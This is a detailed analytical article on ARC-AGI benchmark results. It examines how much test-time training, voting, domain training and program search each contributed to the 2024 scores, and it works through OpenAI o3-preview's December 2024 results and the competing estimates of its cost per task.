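A T5 model has an encoder, which processes the whole task at once so that every token can affect how every other is represented, and a decoder, which then writes the output grid. The ARChitects' model has only a decoder, in which each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so it processes a demonstration input without information from the corresponding output. Cole and Osman found that LongT5 did substantially better than decoder-only models of similar size. They consider the encoder's two-way reading the likely reason, but could not run the experiments to separate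 it from other differences. The ARChitects came within two points of MindsAI with a decoder-only model, so any such advantage can't have been decisive in the contest.

The team's domain training included the public ARC tasks, RE-ARC, puzzles generated from cellular automata and equations, and general text and program code. Code helped more than other text, which Cole and Osman attribute to the close attention to context that code demands. They also built puzzles from grid operations modelled on those in Wind's winning 2020 program. The model had to predict the names of the operations as well as the output grid, and learning both worked better than learning either alone.

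Cole and Osman deliberately gave their synthetic puzzles more information than a solver needs. They observed that when examples leave part of a rule open, the model may store a guess about that part in its weights and later apply the guess to tasks where it is wrong.

During the test, MindsAI made exercises from the demonstration pairs in the way described earlier and updated all the weights, without LoRA. Cole and Osman chose this for its simplicity and reliability, and allow that lighter methods may work too. They offer two explanations of why the training helps:

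- It can correct a wrong reading of the task. In their example, the right answer is the colour of the line that crosses no other line, but the first few demonstrations also fit "the colour of the thinnest line". A solver that settles on thickness needs an error on a later example to make it start again.
- It can improve execution. A model may have identified the rule and still get a cell or two wrong, and an exact-match test gives no credit for that.

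Both are plausible, but the experiments don't separate them.

The system then votes over augmented versions of the task, a step that Cole and Osman call AIRV (augment, inference, reverse augmentation and vote). Voting works because correct answers coincide, while wrong answers tend to differ from each other. The ARChitects' product rule uses more information than a vote, which counts only the grids that the model generated. The product also includes each candidate's probability in versions where the model ranked another candidate higher.

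Cole and Osman tested the parts of their method on the 100 private tasks with a limit of two hours on one P100 GPU, a sixth of the time allowed in the 2024 contest.

| LongT5 model | Domain training | Direct prediction | With voting | With voting and test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% of the data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base | All of the data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
| Large | About 10% of the data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

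For the base model, voting multiplied the score by 2.6, and test-time training then tripled it. The paper reports these as boosts of "260%" and "300%", but the percentages are ratios of the new score to the old, not increases. The rise from test-time training, from 13 to 39 private tasks, is far too large to be chance and is good evidence that weight updates helped MindsAI's model a great deal. However, this evidence comes from a small model that was weak without them.

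The comparison between the rows is less reliable. The large model did better than the base model when both were frozen, but worse when both had test-time training. Cole and Osman conclude that extensive ARC practice matters especially for test-time training. They suggest that this practice teaches the model general habits, such as preferring simple rules and checking a hypothesis against every example, so the short training during the test can adapt it to what is specific to the task.

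A simpler explanation is that the large model trains more slowly and completed less training within two hours. Cole and Osman doubt that this is the full explanation, because the small model, which trains fastest, also gained less than the base model, by a factor of 2.4. But the small model differs from the base model in size as well as in how much practice it had. Training a large model on all of the data would have settled the question, but the team lacked the computing power.

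The 39% is also well below MindsAI's contest score. Cole and Osman attribute the difference to further optimisations and more ARC training, but do not say how much each contributed.

### Barbadillo's entry

In *Solution Summary* (2024), Guillermo Barbadillo describes his system as an extension of MindsAI's approach, which he had pieced together from interviews. He used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has half a billion weights, a sixteenth as many as the ARChitects' model.

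His own addition was to train the model to generate new input grids for a given task as well as predict outputs. He reasoned that a model must represent a task well to produce a convincing new input for it. In an early test on public evaluation tasks, the added training raised the score from 10.7% to 13.1%.

The domain training used 1,420 distinct tasks, including the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Adding the 400,000 synthetic problems that Li and colleagues had generated did not significantly improve results. Adding more original tasks had clearly helped, so Barbadillo guesses that the synthetic problems contained little that was not already in the original tasks.

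During the test, his program trained a separate copy of the model on each of the 100 private tasks for about 300 steps, with one exercise per step. It continued to train the LoRA matrices from the domain training, which seemed to work better than starting with new ones. The model then made 96 predictions on augmented versions of the task, and the program chose among them by vote. For one of the models he trained during the contest, test-time training raised the number of private tasks solved from 11 to 33.

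That tripling matches what Cole and Osman found. Barbadillo's notes from earlier in the contest, *Iteration 5. Search for smaller LLMs*, show similar ratios on the public evaluation tasks. The score rose from 4.6% to 12.4% for a model with half a billion weights, and from 6.5% to 16.8% for Microsoft's Phi-3, which has 3.8 billion.

The final entry also included a program-search solution published after the 2020 contest. It needs no graphics processor, so it could run in the background while the model trained. Barbadillo used each system's first choice as one of the two attempts, so the 40% is a joint score. He doesn't say how many of the 40 tasks the older program solved by itself, and the 33 came from a different model, so the difference of seven is only a rough guide to how much combining the systems helped.

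The model in Barbadillo's entry did not write programs, though Chollet and colleagues describe it as having trained on program-induction exercises. Barbadillo had spent about three weeks rewriting 285 training tasks as Python programs to teach a model to write such programs. The resulting model solved 5% of the public evaluation tasks and one private task at best, and he left it out of the entry.

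Larger Qwen models learned more from the same number of steps but were too slow to train and run in the time allowed. Kaggle gave each contestant 30 hours of graphics-processor time a week, while three daily submissions could use up to 36 hours a day. Barbadillo therefore found it much easier to test his training settings by submitting them than by running them on public tasks. This was legitimate, but some of the 40% score may reflect overfitting to the 100 private tasks.

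He concluded that "Prompting is not enough, test-time fine-tuning is needed". His results support this for models of the size he could run, but not for the much larger commercial models, which the contest excluded. The entrant alijs equalled his score without using a language model.

### The 81% ensemble

Systems that fail on different tasks can do better together, as Barbadillo's entry illustrates. Chollet and colleagues argue that every top-scoring system in 2024 combined transduction with induction, and they put the best score for either alone at around 40%. They count the ARChitects' system among the combined ones. But the ARChitects' published method contains no program search, so it appears to be purely transductive, and it scored 53.5%.

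In December 2024, ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that "a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle solutions" could score 81% on the private set. The announcement does not list the entries or explain how the ensemble chose its answers.

That omission affects whether the 81% can be compared with other scores. It can be if a program combined the entries' outputs and submitted two grids per test input. But if ARC Prize counted a task as solved whenever at least one entry had solved it, nobody could have submitted such a result without knowing which entry to trust on each task.

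The second reading is more likely, because Chollet and colleagues also use "ensembling" for the 49% of private tasks that at least one 2020 entry solved. The share of tasks solved by at least one entry rises quickly as entries are added. Two entries with scores of 53.5% and 40% would together solve 72% of the tasks if their successes were independent. In practice their successes overlap more than that, but the 2024 contest drew 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams, and that many entries could make up for the overlap.

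ARC Prize offered the figure as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation, and it supports that on either reading. It is weaker evidence about test-time training, because the Kaggle entries included program searches as well as retrained models. The ARChitects' experiment also shows that coverage can be much higher than the score. At the lowest threshold, the correct grid was among the candidates for 83.5% of the public tasks, and the system chose it for 71.8%.

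## The 2024 comparison with frozen models

In their technical report on the 2024 contest, Chollet and colleagues went further than claiming that retraining had helped the winning teams' models. They wrote that no frozen system using transduction had scored above 11%. They took the gap between that figure and the leading scores as evidence that a model with fixed weights cannot adapt to new rules. These are the scores on the two hidden test sets:

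| System | Weights during the test | Test set | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Frozen | Semi-private | 1 | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Frozen | Semi-private | 1 | 14% |
| o1-preview | Frozen | Semi-private | 1 | 18% |
| MIT and Cornell | Updated | Semi-private | 2 | 47.5% |
| The ARChitects | Updated | Private | 2 | 53.5% |
| MindsAI | Updated | Private | 2 | 55.5% |

The model called o1-preview was the first public release of OpenAI's o1.

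### The 11% claim

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview both scored above 11% with frozen weights, so the claim holds only if their answers do not count as transduction. But Chollet and colleagues give prompting a language model for the output grid as an example of transduction, and ARC Prize tested the commercial models this way. One might still exclude o1-preview because it reasons at length before it answers and may work out the rule in words, which resembles induction. That argument is harder to make for Claude.

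Chollet and colleagues may have had only the private set in mind, where the commercial models could not run. But a frozen transduction model had scored 18% there too, when Li and colleagues ran a reduced version of their system on Kaggle without test-time training. They published the result a month before the technical report. Cole and Osman later reported the same 18% for a frozen model with voting, and 10% for that model without voting. The 11% may come from Barbadillo, whose model solved 11 private tasks before test-time training.

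The highest score that a frozen model reached by transduction on either hidden set in 2024 was therefore 18%. That correction reduces the gap to the ARChitects' score from 42.5 points to 35.5, which is still a large difference to explain.

### Other differences between the two groups

The systems with updated weights differed from the commercial models in several other ways:

| | Commercial models | Systems with test-time training |
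|---|---|---|
| Domain training | No ARC specialisation that their makers had disclosed | Extensive, often on synthetic ARC-like tasks |
| Candidate answers | One | Many, from rotated or recoloured versions of the task |
| Program search | None | Part of the MIT and Cornell system |
| Attempts that count | One | Two |
| Test set | Semi-private | Mostly private |
| Computing per task | One response | Several minutes on a graphics processor |

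The number of attempts cannot account for the gap. A second attempt can at most double a score, provided the solver submits its likelier answer first. Doubling would bring Claude to 28% and o1-preview to 36%, both well below 47.5%.

The choice of hidden set probably matters little either. Chollet and colleagues warn that the sets differ in difficulty, but Wind's 2020 program scored 20% on the private tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones. The standard error of that difference is about 5.5 points, so the scores don't show that either set is harder. One program is weak evidence, but its scores would very likely have revealed a difference of 30 points or more between the sets.

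The remaining differences are domain training, the choice among many candidates, program search and computing time. Chollet and colleagues consider these less important than the weight updates, because a frozen model can only apply what it learned before the test. But preparation and search may also explain most of the gap. The contest teams had trained their models on ARC-like tasks and let them choose among many answers, and a frozen model could do both.

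### Sampling error

With only 100 tasks in each hidden set, luck also plays a part. If a system solves a proportion $p$ of $n$ tasks, the standard error of its score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.535 \times 0.465}{100}} \approx 0.050$$

or 5 points for the ARChitects. A 95% interval for their score runs from about 44% to 63%, and MindsAI's 55.5% lies well inside it.

Because the two teams attempted the same tasks, their scores can be compared more precisely by looking only at the tasks that one team solved and the other missed. If there are $d$ such tasks, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d}$ points, or 4.5 points when $d$ is 20. A lead of two tasks requires $d$ to be at least 2, so the standard error is at least 1.4 points. The difference between 53.5% and 55.5% is therefore not statistically significant, whichever tasks each team solved.

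Chance could also explain the differences between several other neighbouring scores in the table. MindsAI's lead over the MIT and Cornell system is 8 points with a standard error of about 7, and o1-preview's lead over Claude is 4 points with a standard error of about 5. The gap between the two groups is much larger than chance would produce, since even the smallest difference, from 18% to 47.5%, is more than four standard errors.

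### Akyürek and colleagues' experiments

Comparing the same model with and without test-time training removes most other differences. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) did this with Meta's Llama models of one, three and eight billion weights in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, an earlier version of their few-shot learning paper.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on new examples of the public training tasks, produced with Hodel's RE-ARC programs and varied by rotation, recolouring and similar changes. They also had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 programs that generate new tasks. Adding those tasks to the fine-tuning data lowered the score after test-time training by 5%, so they left them out when training the final model.

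After test-time training on a task, the model answered several rotated and reflected versions of it, each with the demonstration pairs in two orders. The program kept the three most frequent answers within each transformation and chose among these by a final vote. Training and answering took about seven minutes per task on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. The method was too slow for Kaggle's much weaker hardware, so the team has no private-set score.

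The team's tests on 80 public evaluation tasks, 20 from each of four levels of difficulty, show how much the smallest model depended on each part of the method:

| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 29 |
| Base weights stored at lower precision | 26 |
| No loss on the demonstration outputs | 26 |
| One set of LoRA matrices for all tasks | 22 |
| Each pair trained on by itself, with no others in the prompt | 18 |
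| No augmentation in training | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

The team kept everything else at its best setting in each run, so the model without test-time training presumably also used voting. If so, the weight updates account for the rise from 5 tasks to 29. This is good evidence for part of Chollet and colleagues' reading, because the model had already practiced extensively on ARC but still solved very few tasks until it trained on the tasks themselves.

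But training on the task's own pairs without augmentation raises the number of tasks the model solves only from 5 to 13. The other 16 depend on the rotated and recoloured copies, which work because the researchers knew that an ARC puzzle can normally be solved in the same way after its orientation or colours change. So a good part of the model's gain during the test depends on knowledge of ARC that people put into the procedure. Equally short training on a new kind of problem might do much less if nobody had worked out the right augmentations for it.

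The team also found that a model's score after fine-tuning was a poor predictor of its score after test-time training. The model with three billion weights did better than the smallest one when both were frozen, but the two were level once both had trained on each task. Rankings that mix the two kinds of score are therefore hard to interpret, because a frozen score doesn't show how well the same model would do with test-time training.

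For the full public evaluation set of 400 tasks, the researchers used the eight-billion-parameter model and also tried parts of Li and colleagues' system.

| Language model | Test-time training | Program search | Public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues' | No | No | 18.3% |
| Akyürek and colleagues' | Yes | No | 47.1% |
| Li and colleagues' | Yes | No | 53.0% |
| Akyürek and colleagues' | Yes | Li and colleagues' | 58.5% |
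| Li and colleagues' | Yes | Li and colleagues' | 61.9% |

The step from 18.3% to 47.1%, which looks like the cleanest measure of test-time training at this size, may also include a gain from voting. The higher score includes voting, and the paper does not make clear whether the lower one does. The paper's text also gives a different baseline, saying that test-time training raised the score from 39.3% to 47.1%, a gain of 8 points instead of 29. This is probably a mistake, because 39.3% is also the score listed for Li and colleagues' transduction model, which had already had test-time training. Elsewhere the paper gives 36% for the fine-tuned model on the 80 development tasks, about twice its score on the full set.

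The 18.3% is still the most believable of these numbers. Franzen and colleagues' model of the same size, also trained on RE-ARC, scored exactly 18.3% on the same 400 tasks before test-time training and 44.5% with test-time training alone. A true effect of only 8 points for models like these would be surprising.

The 61.9% score matched the average person's 60.2%. A later version of the paper lists the score as 62.8%, apparently because its final table gives partial credit on tasks with several test inputs. But about 9 points came from program search with Li and colleagues' frozen program-writing network, which raised the same retrained model's score from 53.0% to 61.9%.

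ARC Prize presented the 47.5% result under the heading "Test-Time Training", but it combined the two teams' approaches, and the teams' performance had improved after training on the 400,000 synthetic tasks from Cornell. If program search added as much on the semi-private tasks as on the public ones, the retrained model would have scored about 39% by itself. That is still more than twice the best frozen score in the table, though the system had far more training on ARC-style tasks than o1-preview is known to have had.

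Akyürek and colleagues offer further evidence that test-time training changes what a model can do. Li and colleagues' transduction model had solved 42.2% of the tasks that their program search solved. Akyürek and colleagues' procedure raised this to 73.5%, from which they conclude that the training helps the model learn systematic patterns of the kind that programs capture. This may well be true, but the increase is weaker evidence for it than it first appears, because a model that solves more tasks overall will usually solve more of any particular group.

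### Separating voting from test-time training

Li and colleagues tested the same transduction model in four conditions on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with two attempts each time.

| | Without reranking | With reranking |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.125% | 35.25% |
| With test-time training | 39.25% | 43.0% |

Reranking, their version of voting, ranks candidates by how many transposed (rows and columns exchanged) or recoloured versions of the task they appeared in, and breaks ties by the model's average score.

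Test-time training added 10.1 points without reranking and 7.75 with it. Reranking added 6.1 points to the frozen model and 3.75 to the retrained one. The two gains overlap a little, perhaps because both methods correct some of the same errors, though with 400 tasks the overlap could be chance. Reranking alone gave the frozen model nearly half of the total 13.9-point improvement. The 2024 table gives voting only to the retrained systems, so it overstates the effect of their training.

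Li and colleagues also used an unusually weak form of test-time training. They trained one set of LoRA matrices for all 400 tasks, rather than a separate set for each. The training data combined about 12,000 exercises made from the tasks' demonstration pairs with 10,000 practice problems, which were included to keep the model from drifting too far. The same transduction model scored 53.0% with Akyürek and colleagues' procedure, up from 43.0% with the original training and reranking. Akyürek and colleagues attribute the difference to separate matrices for each task, more kinds of augmentation and two-stage voting, but they did not test these one at a time on this model.

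### The effect of domain training

Li and colleagues' models that stayed frozen during the test also scored higher with more training data. The early transduction models, which trained on 100,000 synthetic tasks, solved between 13.5% and 15.25% of the public evaluation tasks. The score was 19.25% with 200,000 tasks and 29.125% with 400,000 tasks from more varied sources, including 100,000 examples from RE-ARC.

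Test-time training raised the score of the model trained on 200,000 practice tasks from 19.25% to 29.75%. A model trained on twice as many tasks scored almost the same with its weights frozen during the test. This is the best support in the 2024 experiments for the view that specialised training explains much of the gap. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the larger set differed in kind as well as size, and the early and final models had different settings.

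On the same public tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and GPT-4o scored 9%, with one attempt per task. A frozen model with eight billion weights therefore beat both after enough training on ARC tasks. Its second attempt at each task may explain its lead over Claude, but not its lead over GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues anticipated the objection that using 400,000 practice problems defeats the purpose of a test of learning from a few examples. They argue that the real training data are the 160 programs that people wrote by hand, and that the synthetic problems only rework these, much as dreams are thought to rework experience. They call the method efficient in its use of examples, though not of computing. This is a fair defence of the method as a way of learning ARC, but it doesn't make the comparison with GPT-4o fairer, because GPT-4o's makers had, as far as anyone knew, written no such programs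 for it.

The public-set results can be put in order to show roughly how much each ingredient contributes:

| System | Public score | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 9% | |
| Li and colleagues' frozen model, two attempts | 29.1% | 20.1 |
| The same model with reranking | 35.3% | 6.1 |
| The same model with Akyürek and colleagues' training and voting | 53.0% | 17.8 |

On this count, the weight updates and the improved voting together account for about 18 of the 44 points, or 18 of 32 if Claude's 21% is the starting point. Both shares are approximate. The step from GPT-4o to Li and colleagues' model changes both the model and its training on ARC-style tasks. The order of the steps also affects the split, because test-time training works much better on a model that already has such training, and the table credits that extra gain to the last step. Even so, neither reading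 is likely to explain the whole gap.

All of these gains are on the public tasks. The frozen model that scored 18% on the private set scored 32.25% on the public one, so the gains may well be smaller in percentage points on the private tasks.

### Frozen models with program search

Greenblatt's program search with GPT-4o had already reached 43% with frozen weights. Jeremy Berman, a software entrepreneur, took a similar approach with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but over more cycles. His method put the programs that came closest to fitting the demonstration pairs into new prompts, and Claude wrote variations of them. ARC Prize reports that it used up to 500 programs and 31 prompts per task. The method also kept some variety among the selected programs, because a search that only improves its current best program can get stuck on a rule that fits only some of the pairs.

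The system scored 53.6% on the semi-private set, where Claude had scored 14% when asked for the grid directly. Both results came from the same model with the same weights. The search also scored higher than the MIT and Cornell system, which got 47.5% on the same tasks, although a 6-point difference could be due to chance.

Berman's result counts against the broader conclusion that frozen models cannot handle new rules, though it does not refute the claim about transduction, since his system used induction. A defender of the broader conclusion could reply that the system as a whole adapts to each task, because it uses the demonstration pairs to select among candidate programs and produces a new program at test time. On that view, a single pass through a fixed model fails, but either weight updates or search can make up for it. This position is reasonable but narrower than the original conclusion,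 and it makes test-time training one of at least two ways to adapt.

Results from Li and colleagues' induction model suggest the same. It started from the same Llama model as their transduction model but learned to write programs. With frozen weights and 20,000 programs per task, it solved 38.0% of the public evaluation tasks, while the frozen transduction model solved 29.1%, or 35.3% with reranking.

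Search of this kind needs a lot of computing. Within Kaggle's limits, Li and colleagues could try only a few hundred programs per task, and their induction model solved 14% of the public tasks and 4% of the private ones. The contest's limits therefore put program search by a small model at a disadvantage too. Li and colleagues wanted their work to encourage program search as an alternative to test-time training, which then dominated the field. They argue that even sophisticated test-time training does not fully replace search, and the 9 points that search added to Akyürek and colleagues' best retrained model supports this.

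### Test-time training without domain training

None of these experiments shows how weight updates affect a model with no ARC practice. Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) tested this in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC*, using two small networks that are not language models. VARC has 18 million weights and treats the grids as images. TRM has 7 million and refines its answer through repeated passes. The researchers combined each of five amounts of domain training, including none, with each of four test-time training settings, and scored every combination on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

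Without domain training, VARC starts each task with random weights and learns about ARC only from that task's demonstration pairs and their augmented copies. It still solved 35.5% of the tasks. This strongly supports the idea that weight updates can teach a network a new rule, since VARC had no earlier training to draw on. Domain training raised its best score only to 40.0%. TRM depended much more on domain training. Its best score was 19.6% without it and 37.5% with it.

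Training on about 20 times as many examples per task at test time, counting repeats, also raised the score in all 20 comparisons, by a median of 6.1 points for VARC and 5.4 for TRM. For VARC, this increased the computing time for all 400 tasks from between 12 and 18 hours on an A100 to more than 190. An adapted score therefore depends on the computing budget as well as the model, as does the score of a frozen model with search, and Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ask researchers to report results at comparable budgets. They ran each combination only once, so the small differences may be noise. They also used test-time training in every combination, so they couldn't measure how well either network would do if it were trained beforehand and then kept frozen.

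### Larger models

Every 2024 experiment that compared the same model with and without weight updates used a model with eight billion parameters or fewer. The commercial models are generally thought to be far larger, and contestants could not retrain them. So for the models in ARC Prize's table, the claim that frozen models cannot adapt rests on a comparison with systems that updated their weights but also differed in almost every other way.

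Results from small models conflict on whether larger models would gain as much from test-time training. In Akyürek and colleagues' tests, the model with three billion weights gained less than the one with one billion, because it started higher and the two finished level. If that continued, a large enough model might gain very little. But Franzen and colleagues found a gain of about 26 points at both three and eight billion weights. Direct prompting results are also inconclusive. GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview scored 18%, both without weight updates during the test, which suggests that frozen models had room to improve through longer reasoning. But 18% was still far below the scores of the small models that trained on each task.

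## OpenAI's o3 result of December 2024 and what it cost per task

On 20 December 2024, less than six weeks after the Kaggle contest closed, ARC Prize announced that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, where o1-preview had scored 18%. With about 170 times as much computing, it scored 87.5%. Like o1, o3 writes a long chain of thought (step-by-step reasoning in words) before it answers, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, its weights stayed fixed during the test. OpenAI released a different model under the name o3 the following April, and the December version became known as o3-preview.

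OpenAI chose the sizes of the two test runs. In the smaller run, o3-preview produced six samples, or separate responses, for each task, and in the larger run it produced 1,024.

| Test set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | 1.3 |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | 13.8 |
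| Public, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | Not given |
| Public, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | Not given |

ARC Prize calls the smaller run "high-efficiency" and the larger one "low-efficiency". Other writers usually call them "low compute" and "high compute", so the labels are easy to mix up.

The previous best score on the semi-private tasks was Berman's 53.6%. The smaller o3-preview run beat it by 22 points, more than three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The public scores are 7 and 4 points above the semi-private ones, within ARC Prize's 10-point threshold for overfitting. But OpenAI had trained o3-preview on public ARC tasks beforehand, and it is not known to have done the same with GPT-4o or o1-preview.

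The semi-private score rose by 11.8 points when the number of samples increased from 6 to 1,024. That is about 7.4 doublings, for an average gain of 1.6 points per doubling.

### How the samples became an answer

ARC Prize's announcement doesn't explain how o3-preview got from 1,024 responses to the grids it submitted. The most likely method is a majority vote. Machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued for this in *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024), partly because OpenAI had already published o1 results that used the most common of 64 answers. Participants in *o3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, passed on similar reports but could not confirm them.

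A vote can make good use of a model that is usually wrong. Suppose that o3-preview gives the right grid in 20% of its samples for some task and the most common wrong grid in 10%, with the rest scattered over many other grids. Six samples contain 1.2 copies of the right grid on average and 0.6 copies of that wrong one, so the right grid often fails to win. In 1,024 samples the expected counts are 205 and 102. The standard deviation of the difference is

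$$\sqrt{1{,}024 \times (0.2 + 0.1 - 0.1^2)} \approx 17$$

so a lead of 102 is about six standard deviations, and the right grid almost always wins. If a wrong grid is the most common one, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain. A LessWrong commenter pointed out what this implies about the tasks that o3-preview solved only in the larger run. If it did use a vote, the right grid probably appeared in only a small share of its samples.

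Chollet offered a different account in the announcement, which he described as speculation. He suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, with some kind of evaluator model guiding it towards the promising ones. He compared this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays board games by exploring many sequences of moves. On his account, each chain of thought is a program written in ordinary language, which the model then carries out.

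Lambert thought the comparison with AlphaZero was misguided. He had estimated from the published chart that each task cost about $5,000, which would buy roughly 80 million tokens at o1's price. No model could write that much in one response, and he thought this was why people speculated about search. But 80 million tokens split among 1,024 samples is about 78,000 tokens each, which is long but believable. He also noted that OpenAI employees had described o3 as simply a model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

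The token counts in the table support his view. The smaller semi-private run used about 55,800 tokens per sample and the larger one about 55,700. Independent samples should give this result, because the length of each doesn't depend on how many others the model writes. The model could still be searching within each sample, but such a search isn't needed to explain the cost of the larger run.

Neither account involves weight updates. Chollet mentioned test-time training only as another way to get the kind of adaptation he saw in o3. The accounts differ on whether o3-preview contradicts the 2024 technical report's claim that frozen transduction had not exceeded 11%. If each chain of thought is a program, as Chollet proposed, o3-preview used a form of induction and the claim doesn't apply to it. If it reasoned, wrote out a grid and used voting, it looks much more like the frozen transduction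 models of 2024, which also used voting.

Either way, a high score on ARC-AGI-1 evidently did not require weight updates. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never encountered and called the result a genuine breakthrough. He also saw a weakness in programs written in ordinary language. Unlike Greenblatt's Python programs, they can't be checked by running them on the demonstration pairs, so another model has to judge them, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar tasks.

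### Tokens multiplied by price

The cost per task is

$$\text{cost per task} = \frac{\text{tokens used}}{\text{number of tasks}} \times \text{price per token}$$

The token counts for the semi-private runs have not changed since December 2024, but the price has changed twice. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to borrow the price of another model each time. Multiplying the semi-private token counts by each price gives these costs:

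| ARC Prize used it from | Price per million tokens | Model with that price | Smaller run, per task | Larger run, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | $60 | o1 | $20.10 | $3,420 |
| 24 March 2025 | $600 | o1-pro | $201 | $34,200 |
| 10 December 2025 | $80 | o3-pro | $26.80 | $4,560 |

Most of the figures in circulation can be traced to one of these rows. The $20 for the smaller run comes from the first price, $200 from the second and $26 from the third. (ARC Prize's table drops the 80 cents, while the text below it rounds the same cost to $27.)

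ARC Prize at first withheld the cost of the larger run because OpenAI had not settled its pricing. It disclosed only that the larger run used 172 times as much compute as the smaller one, and published a chart with cost on one axis. Readers made their own estimates of the cost per task. Lambert's was $5,000, and a LessWrong commenter got $3,644 by measuring the chart's pixels. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* gives the original estimate as about $3,400. All three figures are based on the $60 price.

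The $30,000 in that headline comes from the $600 price. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had read the original chart as showing about $3,000, and he multiplied this by ten after the first repricing (Ord, 2025). Calculating from the token count gives $34,200. A figure of $20,000 matches the total cost of the smaller run at the $600 price, which was $20,100 for all 100 tasks, but it doesn't match the cost per task of either run at any of the three prices.

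Knoop defended the $600 price by saying that o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model, was closer to o3 in how much computing it used to answer. He also said the price was only a stand-in until OpenAI announced one, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, a repost of a TechCrunch article.

That reasoning may count some of the computing twice. Lambert cites a report that o1-pro itself produces several responses and chooses the most common answer. If OpenAI charged more per token to cover the responses that customers never see, the $600 price already includes repeated sampling. ARC Prize's 5.7 billion tokens also appear to include all 1,024 samples, so multiplying the price by the token count would count the sampling twice. The $80 price could have the same problem if o3-pro works in a similar way, so the original $60 may be closest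 to the cost of the computing. Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this without the company's own cost figures.

The price used also changed Ord's judgment of o3. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he thought o3 probably did better than o1 for a given cost, but he couldn't be sure because nobody had tested them at the same cost. After the March repricing raised o3-preview's cost tenfold, he found it barely above the trend for o1 and was less impressed. The December repricing undid most of that increase, as the new $80 price is only a third above the original.

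### Errors in the current table

ARC Prize's table still uses the old token price for the smaller public run, which it lists at $66,772, or $167 per task. Dividing the total by 111 million tokens gives about $600 per million, although a note under the table says that the costs now use $80 per million. At $80, the run would cost $8,880, or about $22 per task. The printed figures make o3-preview seem to have cost six times as much per task on the public set as on the semi-private set, even though it used fewer tokens per task on the public set.

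The larger public run has a different problem, which is that its token and sample counts don't seem to match. On the semi-private tasks, the larger run used 170 times as many tokens as the smaller one, close to the factor of 172 that ARC Prize reported and to the ratio of 1,024 samples to 6. On the public tasks, it used only 86 times as many. The smaller public run used about 46,000 tokens per sample, and the larger one used about 23,000 if it really took 1,024 samples of each task.

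There is no obvious reason why the responses should be half as long when the model writes more of them. The token count would make sense if the run used about 513 samples per task, or if the count left out half of the tasks. ARC Prize's announcement doesn't mention the discrepancy.

The discrepancy greatly changes the estimated cost. ARC Prize originally priced the smaller public run at $6,677. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, multiplied this by 172 to estimate that the larger run cost about $1.15 million. At the same price per token, the listed 9.5 billion tokens would cost $570,000. The semi-private rows have neither problem, so they are a better basis for calculating the cost per task.

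### Whether o3-preview met the rules

The ARC-AGI-Pub rule, as Lambert quotes it, limited spending to $10,000 for all 500 tasks. At the original price, o3-preview's smaller run cost $2,010 on the semi-private tasks and $6,677 on the public ones. The $8,687 total was within the limit, and ARC Prize gave o3-preview first place on that leaderboard. The larger run cost $342,000 on the semi-private tasks alone, more than 34 times the limit.

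At the later prices, the smaller run would also have exceeded the limit, costing about $87,000 at $600 per million tokens or $11,560 at $80. ARC Prize did not disqualify it, and doing so over a price adopted afterwards would have made little sense. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) confirms that the smaller run was eligible and that the larger one took place with the limits lifted.

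The larger run disappeared from ARC Prize's chart after the March repricing. ARC Prize noted that the chart showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord took this to mean $10,000 per task, which fits what happened to both runs. The larger one was on the chart when its estimated cost was about $3,400 per task and was gone once the estimate rose to about $34,000. The smaller one stayed on the chart at $200 per task, although its total for 100 tasks was now $20,100. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still had the same note in September 2026, with no indication of whether the limit applies to one task or to a whole test.

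Neither run would have been eligible for the Kaggle contest, whatever it cost, because o3-preview ran on OpenAI's servers and contest entries had no internet access. ARC Prize kept that restriction for 2026. Neither run could have won the Grand Prize either. The larger run scored above the required 85%, but on the semi-private tasks and with a model that OpenAI had not released. The smaller run scored below 85% on both sets.

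### Compared with people and Kaggle entries

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task to solve the puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, o3's smaller run cost about five times as much per task, and its larger run about 900 times as much.

| Solver | Cost per task | Score | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franzen and colleagues' later system | $0.019 | 71.6% | Public |
| Kaggle entry, 2024 | About $0.10 | Up to 55.5% | Private |
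| Paid human solver | About $5 | Not given | Not given |
| o3-preview, 6 samples | $26.80 | 75.7% | Semi-private |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | $4,560 | 87.5% | Semi-private |

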